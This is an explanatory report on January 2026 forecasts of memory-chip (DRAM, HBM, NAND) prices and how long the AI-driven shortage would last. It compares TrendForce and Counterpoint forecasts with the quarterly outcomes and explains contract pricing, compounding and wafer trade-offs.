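# January 2026 forecasts of memory-chip prices and of how long the AI-driven shortage would last

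## Memory chips, how they are priced, and the market at the start of 2026

Memory chips hold the data that computers, phones and servers are using or will need later. In 2025, companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) ordered more of these chips than the makers could produce, and prices rose. In January 2026, market researchers, share analysts, the largest memory makers and the head of a chip-design company forecast how much further prices would rise and how long the shortage would last. By early December 2026, most of the price forecasts had proved far too low, while the forecasts of a shortage through 2027 could not yet be judged. Comparing the forecasts takes some care because they often covered different products, prices and periods.

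### DRAM, HBM and NAND flash

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds data in use, such as the open tabs in a browser, and loses that data when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked on a base chip. The stack sits beside an AI processor in the same package instead of on a plug-in module. HBM is fast because each stack has many data connections. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-engineering conference, gives about a thousand per stack for the HBM3E generation and two thousand for its successor, HBM4. Conventional DRAM here means all other DRAM, which is used in ordinary servers, PCs and phones. DDR5 is the current generation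 for PCs and servers, and DDR4 is the previous one.

Three companies make nearly all DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Their shares of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025 were 36%, 32.1% and 22.4%, according to *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher whose price surveys the industry follows closely. The next largest maker is China's CXMT, whose share reached 9.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). In NAND flash, the same three companies also compete with Kioxia and SanDisk, and Samsung led in that quarter with only 29.3%, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

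### Why more HBM means less of everything else

Chip makers work on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into chips, and a fab (a chip factory) can process only a limited number of wafers a month. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM and conventional DRAM come off the same production lines. Using more wafers for one therefore leaves fewer for the other.

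Making HBM instead of DDR5 reduces the total amount of memory that can be produced. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at three to one, meaning each bit of HBM uses the wafer capacity that would have yielded about three bits of DDR5. He said the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. At the 2026 conference, Micron attributed the extra silicon to chip design, advanced packaging and manufacturing complexity. By June 2026, the company put the ratio at "more than three", according to S&P Global (2026). These figures are Micron's own, and the ratios at Samsung and SK Hynix may be somewhat different.

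Suppose a fab can process 100 wafers, and each wafer gives either 3 units of conventional DRAM or 1 unit of HBM (the numbers are invented, apart from the 3-to-1 ratio). The maker starts with 10 wafers on HBM and increases that to 25 as AI orders arrive.

| | 10 wafers on HBM | 25 wafers on HBM |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 10 units | 25 units |
| Conventional DRAM | 270 units | 225 units |
| All DRAM | 280 units | 250 units |

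The maker has gained 15 units of HBM and given up 45 units of conventional DRAM, a sixth of what PC, phone and server makers used to receive. If a year of solid progress in manufacturing then raises the yield of every wafer by 20%, conventional output climbs from 225 units back to the original 270, and any growth in demand for conventional DRAM goes unmet. If the ratio worsens to four to one, the same 25 units of HBM take up 33 wafers instead of 25, and conventional output drops to 200 units without the 20% improvement.

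More wafers would solve the problem, but they need more factory space, and that takes years to build.

According to TrendForce, cloud providers (companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that build and run data centers) also extended their purchases in late 2025 from AI servers to general-purpose ones, which use conventional DRAM. Demand for conventional DRAM therefore jumped just as its share of the wafers was shrinking. Jishnu and Ansari describe HBM as the product with the higher margins, but as early as October 2025 TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. As conventional memory prices rose, makers had less reason to favor HBM. Existing commitments limited how fast they could move wafers back to conventional memory; Micron, for example, had already agreed price and volume for its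 entire 2026 HBM supply.

### Contract prices and spot prices

Large buyers agree a contract price with the memory makers, usually for a quarter. Smaller buyers and traders pay the spot price for immediate delivery on the open market. The contract market is by far the larger, and made up over 90% of all DRAM sales according to TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019).

No exchange publishes contract prices, because the terms are confidential. For mobile memory, TrendForce's price service, DRAMeXchange, says it surveys makers and buyers about prices and publishes only a high, a low and an average, because prices vary with the customer, the volume and market conditions. A reported 50% rise in contract prices is therefore a survey estimate, and some buyers will have paid much more or less than it implies.

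Spot prices are easier to watch than contract prices but can mislead. In July 2019 they rose by 24% on average after Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking materials to South Korea. Memory makers were holding three to five months of stock at the time, and the contract price of a mainstream 8-gigabyte DDR4 product fell that month from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce explained that spot prices often hint at the market's direction, but inventories decide whether a real turn follows. The reverse happened in spring 2026, when spot prices fell although the shortage continued. Tom's Hardware reported in *After jumping 2,200% over the last twelve months, DDR4 spot prices fall* that DDR4 and DDR5 chips had become about 5% cheaper on the spot market in a month, partly because Chinese distributors were selling off stock, while TrendForce projected a further rise of 58–63% in contract prices for the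 quarter.

Forecasters use two other measures. A blended price averages conventional DRAM and HBM, whose prices can move in opposite directions. In early 2026, conventional contract prices nearly doubled while HBM contract prices declined, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). An average selling price is a maker's revenue divided by the quantity it sold, and it can rise much less than contract prices. In the last quarter of 2025, conventional contract prices rose 45–50%, but average selling prices rose about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK Hynix and 17% at Micron. TrendForce attributed SK Hynix's smaller gain to its larger share of HBM, whose prices move less, and Micron's to having settled its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals.

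### Quarterly, year-end and average rises

The same price changes can produce three very different percentages, depending on which periods are compared. A quarter-on-quarter rise compares one three-month period with the one before. A year-end rise compares the last quarter of a year with the last quarter of the previous year. A rise in the yearly average compares the average price over all four quarters with the previous year's average.

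If memory costs 100 in every quarter of one year and then rises 20% in each quarter of the next, the quarterly prices are 120, 144, 173 and 207, because each rise builds on the last. By the end of the year the price has more than doubled. A quarterly rise of *r*, repeated four times, gives a year-end rise of (1 + *r*)⁴ − 1. The average price for the year is about 161, only 61% higher than the year before, because it includes the cheaper early quarters.

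| Rise in every quarter | Year-end rise | Rise in yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 28% |
| 20% | 107% | 61% |
| 50% | 406% | 205% |

A forecaster who predicts that prices will rise 20% a quarter and one who predicts that the year's average price will rise 61% may be predicting the same prices. Prices also keep rising when their growth slows. Rises of 50%, 20% and 10% in successive quarters leave the price at almost twice its starting level.

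A yearly average can also rise in a year when the price does not. Suppose the price is 80 for three quarters and 120 in the fourth, so that the average for the year is 90. If the price then stays at 120 for the whole of the next year, the yearly average still goes up by a third. Because prices surged in late 2025, every forecast of the 2026 average included a rise of this kind. Jishnu and Ansari reported in January that analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of conventional DRAM to be 116% higher in 2026 than in 2025, but part of that increase had already happened by the time of the report.

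### The market on the eve of January 2026

Reuters interviewed almost 40 people across the industry for *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. Two of them said that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had gone to Micron in October 2025 with open-ended orders for as much as it could deliver, whatever the price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix to lobby for supply. Buyers with thinner margins had to match the prices these companies were willing to pay. In Tokyo's electronics district, the price of 32 gigabytes of DDR5 rose from around 17,000 yen in mid-October to over 47,000, and shops limited how much each customer could buy.

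Makers had too little DRAM in stock to absorb the demand. Their average inventory had fallen from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks in October 2025, according to TrendForce figures cited by Reuters. Michigan Public's *Memory loss* reports a late-December estimate by Avril Wu, a senior research vice president at TrendForce, that demand exceeded supply by 10%. A gap of that size can cause much larger price rises when buyers cannot do without a part and makers cannot quickly produce more of it, because the price has to climb a long way before enough buyers stop buying.

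Conventional DRAM contract prices rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the blended price rose 50–55%. TrendForce's early forecast for the quarter was 8–13%. On 29 October it raised the forecast to 18–23% and warned that it would probably have to raise it again. By 26 November, in TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), the forecast had reached 45–50%. TrendForce was surveying buyers and sellers in the middle of their negotiations, yet it more than doubled its estimate in four weeks. These revisions, all upward, are a reason to treat any January forecast as provisional.

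TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) of 31 December described Samsung as leading another round of price increases and projected that server memory prices would rise faster than in the fourth quarter. Wu expected DRAM prices to rise another 40% in the first quarter of 2026, while TrendForce forecast a 55% rise, CNBC reported in January.

### How to read a forecast of duration

A forecast that the shortage will last "beyond 2026" is right if the shortage continues into January 2027, while "through 2027" requires it to continue until the end of December 2027, almost a year longer. "Until 2027" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means that the shortage ends as 2027 begins, but people also use it loosely for some unstated point during that year. If supply caught up with demand in March 2027, "beyond 2026" would be right, "through 2027" would be wrong, and "until 2027" would be right only in the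 loose sense.

The type of memory a forecast covers also matters. In November 2026 TrendForce expected DRAM supply to stay tight throughout 2027 but NAND flash to return to oversupply, with falling contract prices, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). If that happens, a forecast of a "memory shortage" through 2027 would be right about DRAM but wrong about NAND.

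Three signs together would show that a shortage has ended: contract prices fall, makers fill orders in full, and inventories recover.

A slower rise in contract prices is not enough to show that the shortage has ended; prices have to fall. *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that conventional DRAM prices will rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, slowing to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, without falling at any point. Prices can also slow for reasons that have little to do with supply. According to *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026), by late 2026 long-term agreements (supply contracts of a year or more) put price ceilings on nearly half of the volume that buyers were purchasing, and PC and phone makers were near the limit of what they could absorb. Under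 a ceiling, a buyer can pay a steady price and still not get enough chips. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported slower price growth alongside worsening shortages, with industry sources expecting the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, so the two disagree about supply even though both saw prices slowing.

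Whether a maker can fill its orders is therefore a useful check on whether it is still in a shortage. In December 2025 Mehrotra said that Micron could not meet its customers' demand in any market segment. The shortage is over for a maker once it delivers everything its customers ask for. Orders can overstate demand, though, because a buyer who expects to receive only half of an order has a reason to ask for twice as much.

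Inventories have no single normal level. TrendForce considered six weeks of stock excessive in March 2019, but makers held 13–17 weeks in late 2024. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports 31 weeks during the glut of early 2023. These counts may not all cover the same stock, so the trend over several months is a better guide than any threshold. In the second quarter of 2026, makers' inventories were still at historic lows.

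Memory prices can fall quickly once a boom ends. TrendForce's *Q1 DRAM Contract Prices Witness Sharpest Decline Since 2011* (2019) describes an earlier case in which contract prices dropped in the last quarter of 2018, chipmakers' inventories kept growing, and price cuts failed to bring buyers back. TrendForce had projected a 25% fall for the following quarter, but the fall came to nearly 30%.

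## TrendForce's forecast of a 55% price rise, reported by CNBC

On 5 January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 55–60% for conventional DRAM and 33–38% for NAND flash in the first quarter, compared with the previous quarter (*Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*, 2026). Around 10 January, CNBC reported that TrendForce expected average DRAM prices to rise 50–55% over the same period. Conventional DRAM prices actually rose 93–98% that quarter.

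### What the 55% referred to

The two ranges probably belong to two different averages. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reproduced TrendForce's January table, which shows conventional DRAM up 55–60% and the blended price, labelled "HBM Blended", up 50–55%. CNBC's range is also 50–55%, which is good evidence, though the only evidence, that it refers to the blended price. If so, the two reports do not contradict each other, even though their ranges overlap only at 55%.

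On either reading, the 55% was an average rise that included the memory in PCs, phones and ordinary servers, so it did not measure the price of AI memory alone. Contract prices for HBM, the memory used beside AI processors, were falling in early 2026.

TrendForce forecast the 55% rise for a single quarter: memory that cost $100 in late 2025 would cost $155 in the first quarter of 2026. A 55% rise over the whole year would be much milder, at about 11.6% a quarter. The forecast did not cover the other three quarters, but in late December TrendForce's Avril Wu told NPR that she did not expect prices to come down in 2026, as Michigan Public reported.

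### The reasoning in January

TrendForce expected prices to rise even where demand for memory was weak. Notebook shipments were falling, phone makers usually need less memory early in the year, and demand for graphics memory had weakened after Nvidia's sales targets for its RTX 6000 series were cut. But TrendForce argued that supply to these markets was shrinking faster than demand, because DRAM makers were moving their most advanced production and new capacity to servers and HBM. Graphics memory uses much the same production processes as DDR5, so it became scarce along with DDR5.

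Server memory was under the most pressure. American cloud providers had been bringing their orders forward since late 2025, and their record of large purchases helped them get more of any extra supply. Memory makers had almost no stock left, so shipments could grow only as fast as wafer output. TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by more than 60%. Memory makers had also cut deliveries to PC manufacturers, some of which were buying memory at higher prices from the companies that assemble chips into modules.

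TrendForce sells market research and price data, and it does not gain directly when memory gets more expensive. But it depends on makers and buyers for its information, and during a negotiation a maker has a reason to quote high and a buyer has a reason to understate what it will pay. TrendForce's January forecast was far too low, whereas leaning too far toward the sellers would have made it too high.

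### Four estimates for one quarter

| Date | Estimate for the first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | about 40% (Wu, for DRAM in general) |
| 5 January 2026 | 55–60% (conventional DRAM) |
| 2 February 2026 | 90–95% (conventional DRAM) |
| 1 June 2026 | 93–98% (conventional DRAM, the outcome) |

If the late-2025 price is set at 100, TrendForce's January forecast for the first quarter was 155–160. The actual price reached 193–198, about 25% higher than forecast. Wu's estimate, made eight days before TrendForce's, was equivalent to 140.

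TrendForce's February estimate, in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), was close to the outcome. But by then a month of the quarter had passed and some large buyers had settled their contracts, so the estimate partly reflected prices they had already accepted. Most American smartphone brands, for example, had begun finalizing their contracts in late 2025.

TrendForce raised its blended forecast from 50–55% in January to 80–85% in February. In June it reported the actual price rise only for conventional DRAM, but it also put the industry's total DRAM revenue 81% above the previous quarter's. If makers shipped about as much as before, the average price of all DRAM rose by about 80%, far more than the 50–55% that CNBC cited.

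### Why the January forecast was too low

In January, TrendForce expected weaker notebook shipments to hold back demand for memory. On 2 February, it reported that PC shipments in the last quarter of 2025 had beaten expectations and left PC memory short across the market. Memory inventories were falling even at the largest PC makers, which had guaranteed allocations from the memory makers. TrendForce now expected PC DRAM prices to more than double in the first quarter of 2026, which would be the largest quarterly rise on record.

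The February table in Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) lets readers follow each product's price over two quarters. The last column below compounds the two rises.

| Product | Rise in Q4 2025 | February forecast for Q1 2026 | Price after both, compared with Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC DRAM | 38–43% | 105–110% | 2.8–3.0 times |
| Server DRAM | 53–58% | 88–93% | 2.9–3.0 times |
| Phone DRAM (LPDDR5X) | 43–48% | 88–93% | 2.7–2.9 times |
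| All conventional DRAM | 45–50% | 90–95% | 2.8–2.9 times |

PC memory had the smallest price rise of these products in late 2025 and the largest in early 2026, and its total rise over the two quarters was almost the same as server memory's. Part of the surprise was therefore PC buyers catching up with prices that server buyers were already paying. Both kinds of memory come off the same production lines, so a maker has little reason to sell to a PC company for much less than a cloud provider offers. By the end of March, TrendForce was itself using the term "catch-up pricing".

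When TrendForce published its forecast on 5 January, the biggest buyers were also still negotiating, so it had to guess how their talks would end. Cloud providers and server makers in North America and China were working out their annual supply agreements in January. As they competed for limited supply, TrendForce raised its forecast for the increase in server DRAM prices from "more than 60%" to around 90%. Chinese phone makers were further behind, with contracts for the last quarter of 2025 still to complete. TrendForce did not expect much progress on their new contracts until the end of February, after the Lunar New Year.

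The third reason, from TrendForce's June report on the quarter, was that the cloud providers were buying memory for general-purpose servers. They had been ordering HBM, low-power memory and high-capacity RDIMMs (the memory modules that servers use), and now wanted RDIMMs in a wider range of capacities.

These explanations are convincing, though TrendForce knew parts of them in January. Its forecast that month described memory makers with almost nothing in stock and cloud providers rushing to buy. In December, Wu had said that buyers who wanted chips sooner were paying two to three times as much, according to Michigan Public. Those prices were already well above what a 55% rise in contract prices would produce. TrendForce underestimated how quickly the large contracts would move toward them, as it had a quarter earlier.

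### The second, third and fourth quarters

TrendForce published each of the four quarterly forecasts within about a week of the quarter's start, so they are roughly comparable. It did not always give a percentage for the actual price change. Where it didn't, changes in DRAM revenue are a partial guide, although they include HBM and depend on how much memory the makers shipped.

| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast for conventional DRAM | Outcome | Change in total DRAM revenue |
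|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55–60% | 93–98% | +81% |
| Second | 58–63% | "sharp rises", with no percentage | +59.5% |
| Third | 13–18% | 13–18%, an estimate from early October | +24.5% |
| Fourth | 10–15% | quarter not over | not yet known |

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), published on 31 March, forecast that contract prices would rise another 58–63% in the second quarter. TrendForce now expected less demand for PCs, but memory makers were also cutting deliveries to PC companies. The memory in some cheap consumer electronics cost more than the finished product sold for. The manufacturers of these products had started to buy slightly less memory, but the large memory makers were leaving that part of the market even faster. TrendForce still had the same forecast on 1 June, two months into the quarter.

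TrendForce reported the results in *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, which attributed the increase to sharp rises in conventional contract prices. Shipments grew only modestly, so the average price of all DRAM must have risen by a little less than 59.5%. Conventional DRAM prices probably rose by more than that, because HBM contract prices had fallen in 2026 and pulled the average down. This is consistent with the forecast rise of 58–63%, and also with a somewhat larger one.

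Price growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter, mainly because PC and phone makers could not absorb much more. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 13–18% on 3 July. Other reports that week gave higher figures. TechNews' *三星態度強硬 傳 Q3 通用型 DRAM、LPDDR 擬漲價 20%* (2026), citing Korean press, reported that Samsung was asking for up to 20% more for general-purpose DRAM. Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, cited industry sources who said that suppliers had signaled rises of around 30%, and more for server modules. These were the prices sellers wanted, and some buyers could refuse them. Phone makers, for example, had largely finished restocking, and in August TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) projected that phone memory prices would rise only 8–13% and that the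 talks would drag on.

Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that in early October TrendForce still expected a price rise for the quarter of 13–18% for conventional DRAM and 8–13% for the blended price. Judging by the revenue figures, this may have been too low. For revenue to grow 24.5% on a blended price rise of 8–13%, makers would have had to ship 10–15% more memory in the quarter, and in September TrendForce was expecting modest growth in shipments. So either shipments or prices grew much faster than it had forecast. On 1 December TrendForce named conventional contract prices as the main driver of the revenue growth, Evertiq reported. North American cloud providers had signed multi-year agreements and then ordered more RDIMMs. This suggests that prices rose faster than forecast, though TrendForce has not published a revised percentage.

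TrendForce forecasts that in the fourth quarter conventional DRAM prices will rise 10–15% and the blended price 15–20%. It repeated the first figure at an event in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes, and both figures on 1 December. A year earlier, its forecast for the same quarter had more than doubled by late November, so this one looks much steadier.

In early December TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026) relayed a report from the Korean newspaper ETNews that Samsung had raised its DRAM prices by around 20% from the previous quarter. Because HBM and server memory were leading the increase, the right comparison is with the blended forecast. The 20% is at the top of that range, so it is not another upward surprise.

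### The October figures of 80%, 40% and 20%

A second set of figures, also attributed to TrendForce, circulated in October. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial site, put the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and forecast a rise of about 20% in the fourth. These figures are much higher than the survey's for the same quarters.

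They do not appear to come from the survey. Eastmoney described TrendForce as citing several other reports. TrendForce's news desk collects reports from elsewhere and, according to TrendForce, operates independently of its research team. The research team's forecast for the fourth quarter was 10–15% both before and after the October item.

The item does not tie these prices to a maker or a product, so it is unclear whose they are. Samsung is an obvious candidate for the 20%, given the ETNews report, but the earlier figures do not fit it. Samsung's DRAM revenue grew 19.4% in the third quarter, so a 40% rise in its average price would have required its shipments to fall by about 15%. Micron's revenue grew only 10.4% that quarter. SK Hynix's revenue grew 43.4% in the third quarter, which is consistent with a 40% price rise, but only 37.9% in the second, far too little for an 80% rise in its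 average price unless shipments fell sharply.

So the figures cannot plausibly be the company-wide average for any of the three large makers. They could describe a single product, such as server modules, or new orders not covered by the price ceilings in long-term agreements. Either way, they are unsuitable for checking TrendForce's forecasts.

### The rise over the whole of 2026

The calculation below multiplies the four quarterly rises, using the actual rise for the first quarter and TrendForce's forecasts for the other three. It sets the price in the last quarter of 2025 at 100.

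| Quarter of 2026 | Rise | Price at the low end | Price at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | 193 | 198 |
| Second | 58–63% | 305 | 323 |
| Third | 13–18% | 345 | 381 |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 379 | 438 |

Conventional DRAM would end the year at 3.8 to 4.4 times its late-2025 price. A 55% rise over the whole year would have brought it to only 1.55 times, so a buyer who budgeted on that reading would have set aside well under half of what they needed.

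The price rose by more in the second quarter than in the first, even though the percentage increase was much smaller. With the 2025 price set at 100, it rose to between 193 and 198 in the first quarter, then by another 112 to 125 in the second. Even the fourth quarter's 10–15% increase adds between a third and a little over half of the 2025 price.

The error in January's forecast also affects the price level for the rest of the year. If the first quarter's rise had been 55–60% and the later percentages had stayed the same, the price would have ended the year at 3.0 to 3.5 times its starting level.

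Revenue provides a rough check on these numbers. The industry's DRAM revenue rose from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a 3.6-fold increase. The table puts prices at 3.4 to 3.8 times their starting level by then, while the October figures of 80% and 40% would put them at almost five times. Revenue includes HBM, and shipments changed as well, but the survey's figures fit the revenue increase much better.

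Both of those revenue figures come from TrendForce. Counterpoint, another market research firm, estimated that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That is about 4.5 times as much revenue for the same amount of memory. TrendForce's percentages for conventional DRAM over the same four quarters compound to a similar increase, to between 5.0 and 5.7 times the starting price. Counterpoint's figure should be lower because it includes HBM and because the prices makers receive can lag new contract prices.

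### NAND flash

On 2 February TrendForce also raised its January forecast for the increase in NAND flash prices from 33–38% to 55–60%, and warned that the figure might go higher.

The DRAM shortage contributed to the rise in NAND prices. TrendForce reported that DRAM had become so profitable that makers were converting some NAND production lines to it, while orders for NAND already far exceeded what the factories could produce. Cloud providers were also stockpiling solid-state drives for data centers. In January, TrendForce expected prices to rise most for PC drives, by at least 40%, because makers were diverting supply from them to data-center drives. By February, it expected prices for data-center drives to rise by a record 53–58%.

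For the second quarter, TrendForce forecast a 70–75% rise in NAND prices, more than for DRAM. It expected the worst shortage in the storage chips inside phones and cars. Makers can use much of the same capacity for data-center drives, which earn them far more. TrendForce did not expect much new NAND capacity until late 2027 or 2028. The combined revenue of the five largest NAND brands rose 77% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce. If prices rose 70–75%, the makers must have shipped 1–4% more than in the previous quarter, which is believable for an industry with little room to expand.

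In July TrendForce cut its forecast of the coming quarter's price rise to 10–15%. PC makers had stocked up in the first half of the year and were resisting another increase. Phone makers had done most of their buying, and phone storage, which had been very scarce in spring, was easier to get. TrendForce also expected raw NAND wafer prices to rise much more slowly because demand for memory cards and USB drives was so weak.

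TrendForce forecast that NAND prices would rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter, faster than in the third, while price growth for conventional DRAM would slow. Evertiq reported that data-center drives were the only memory category in which TrendForce expected price growth to speed up. TrendForce projected that demand for these drives, measured in bits, would grow by more than 80% in 2026, and customers had already reserved most of the additional supply.

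Multiplying the February forecast for the first quarter by the later forecasts for the other three puts NAND at 3.3 to 3.9 times its late-2025 price by the end of 2026. This is less certain than the DRAM figure because even the first-quarter number is a forecast, made a month into the quarter. The third-quarter number is also uncertain because Evertiq's October table gives TrendForce's later estimate as "18~13%", evidently a misprint for either 8–13% or 13–18%. With either range, the total would stay between about 3.3 and 4.0 times the late-2025 price.

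## Counterpoint's forecasts for the first half of 2026

On 6 January 2026, a day after TrendForce published a forecast for a single quarter, Counterpoint Research published one covering two. Counterpoint expected memory prices to rise 40–50% in the first quarter, as they had in the last quarter of 2025, with the increase slowing to around 20% in the second. The title of the note, Hwang and Choi's *Memory Prices Soar by 50% in Q4, Rally to Continue in 2026* (2026), gave only the top of the range for late 2025, as press reports often did.

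In the first quarter, prices rose about twice as fast as Counterpoint expected, and in the second, probably about three times as fast. Price growth slowed in the third quarter, when prices were already around three times their late-2025 level.

### How the forecast changed between November and February

Counterpoint Research's *Advanced Memory Prices Likely to Double as DRAM Crunch Spreads* (19 November 2025) forecast that prices would rise 30% in the last quarter of 2025 and "possibly" 20% more early in 2026. A month later, Counterpoint's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) put the late-2025 rise at about 50% but still forecast only "20% or more" for the first quarter of 2026. The last column of the table below compounds the rises, with the late-2025 price set at 100.

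| Date of forecast | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Price by the second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 20% or more | not given separately; 40% over both quarters | about 140 |
| 6 January 2026 | 40–50% | about 20% | 168–180 |
| 5–9 February 2026 | 80–90% so far | about 20% | 216–228 |

The 40% price rise that CNBC cited on 6 January was Counterpoint's December forecast. Webull's *Why Samsung, Micron, And SK Hynix Are Printing Money In 2026* (2026) credits the figure to Counterpoint and gives the period as "through the second quarter of 2026". Counterpoint had used the same number in its December forecast of phone sales, which Gizmochina reported. On the day CNBC cited it, Counterpoint was replacing it with a forecast that compounds to 68–80% over the same two quarters. The new forecast also included a 40% figure, but for the first quarter alone, so the two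 forecasts are easy to confuse.

Counterpoint's estimate for the second quarter hardly changed. If prices rise 20% and then reach 40% above their starting level, the second rise is about 17%. Counterpoint's second-quarter estimate was around 20% in January and still 20% on 9 February, according to *Memory & NAND Prices Surged Over 90% In Q1 2026* (Mujtaba, 2026), while its first-quarter estimate quadrupled. Counterpoint may therefore have forecast a slowdown in January more because it was revising only the quarter that buyers and sellers were then negotiating than because of any argument about spring.

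By 5 February, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) reported that prices had already risen 80–90%. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 25* (2026), MS Hwang, the firm's research director for memory, acknowledged that the surge was "outstripping earlier projections". Counterpoint's figures cover NAND flash and HBM as well as conventional DRAM, so they don't match TrendForce's exactly. The two firms also disagreed about HBM: Counterpoint saw prices rising for some HBM3E products in a quarter when TrendForce saw HBM contract prices falling.

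A single product gives a cleaner test. Counterpoint tracks the contract price of a 64-gigabyte RDIMM, a common server module.

| Period | Price of a 64 GB RDIMM |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $255 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $450 |
| January forecast for March 2026 | $700 |
| First quarter of 2026, as reported on 5 February | over $900 |

In November 2025, Counterpoint's "highly constrained scenario" was that the module's price would double between early 2025 and the end of 2026. The price more than tripled in two quarters. In January, Counterpoint wrote that a price of $1,000 at some point in 2026 "would not be surprising", and in February it expected the module to pass that price in the second quarter.

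The memory makers may not have foreseen the rise either. On 6 January TrendForce's news desk cited a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung that Samsung and SK Hynix were asking Microsoft, Google and other large customers to pay 60–70% more for server DRAM. According to Counterpoint, the price of the server module had doubled within a month.

Counterpoint's forecasts were too low, and neither its customer base nor Hwang's work history explains why. Counterpoint sells its price data by subscription to both phone makers and chip makers, so it has customers on both sides of a price negotiation. Hwang used to work at Samsung Electronics and as an analyst at brokerages.

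### The case for an early slowdown

Past memory booms ended when high prices cut demand and new supply arrived. Senior analyst Jeongku Choi applied this reasoning to 2026 in Counterpoint's December note, expecting price rises to ease from the second half of the year because makers would fix production processes that had given trouble in 2025 and buyers would start to resist higher prices.

In November, Hwang had expected every major DRAM maker to raise output by more than 20% in 2026. He thought SK Hynix was pushing production, CXMT might produce more than expected, and even Micron, usually careful about returns on investment, was unlikely to hold back. In January, Counterpoint put growth in DRAM output at 24%.

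Demand for cheap phones was under the most pressure. Hwang called cost increases of this size "simply not sustainable at the low end", according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Shipments to Drop in 2026 as Memory Shortage Pushes Prices Higher*. Mims (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All* that Hwang expected memory to rise from under 10% of the cost of phones and other gadgets to as much as 30%. The market researcher IDC's worst case at the time was that phone sales would fall 5% and PC sales nearly 9%. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI*, Hwang (2025) also warned that high prices could "trigger cyclical downturns despite structural demand growth".

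This was a reason to expect prices to rise more slowly, but Counterpoint did not forecast that they would fall in 2026. Hwang answered "There is no limit" on 16 January when the Journal raised the question of how much other manufacturers would have to pay as AI companies took more capacity.

The supply part of the argument has held up badly. TrendForce's Avril Wu told the Journal that almost no new capacity would open before 2027 and that new capacity would make no meaningful difference until 2028. Extra output in 2026 therefore had to come mostly from existing fabs. Counterpoint itself later estimated that DRAM shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 4% higher than a year earlier. That is far below the 24% growth forecast for 2026 output, although one quarter's shipments are not directly comparable with a full year's output.

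The part about demand was sounder, but consumers bought too little of the memory supply to end the shortage by cutting back. TrendForce expected data centers to take more than 70% of the high-end memory produced in 2026. If all other buyers took 30% and cut their purchases by a tenth, they would free 3% of output, much less than the 10% shortfall Wu had estimated in December.

### Why the slowdown did not come in the second quarter

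Counterpoint's phone research shows that the 20% forecast for the second quarter was far too low. In early June, Counterpoint Research's *2026 smartphone shipments to post worst annual decline on record* (2026) reported that phone memory prices were on track to triple between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If phone memory rose 80–90% in the first quarter, like memory as a whole, it would have had to rise another 58–67% in the second to triple. TrendForce forecast a 58–63% rise for conventional DRAM that quarter.

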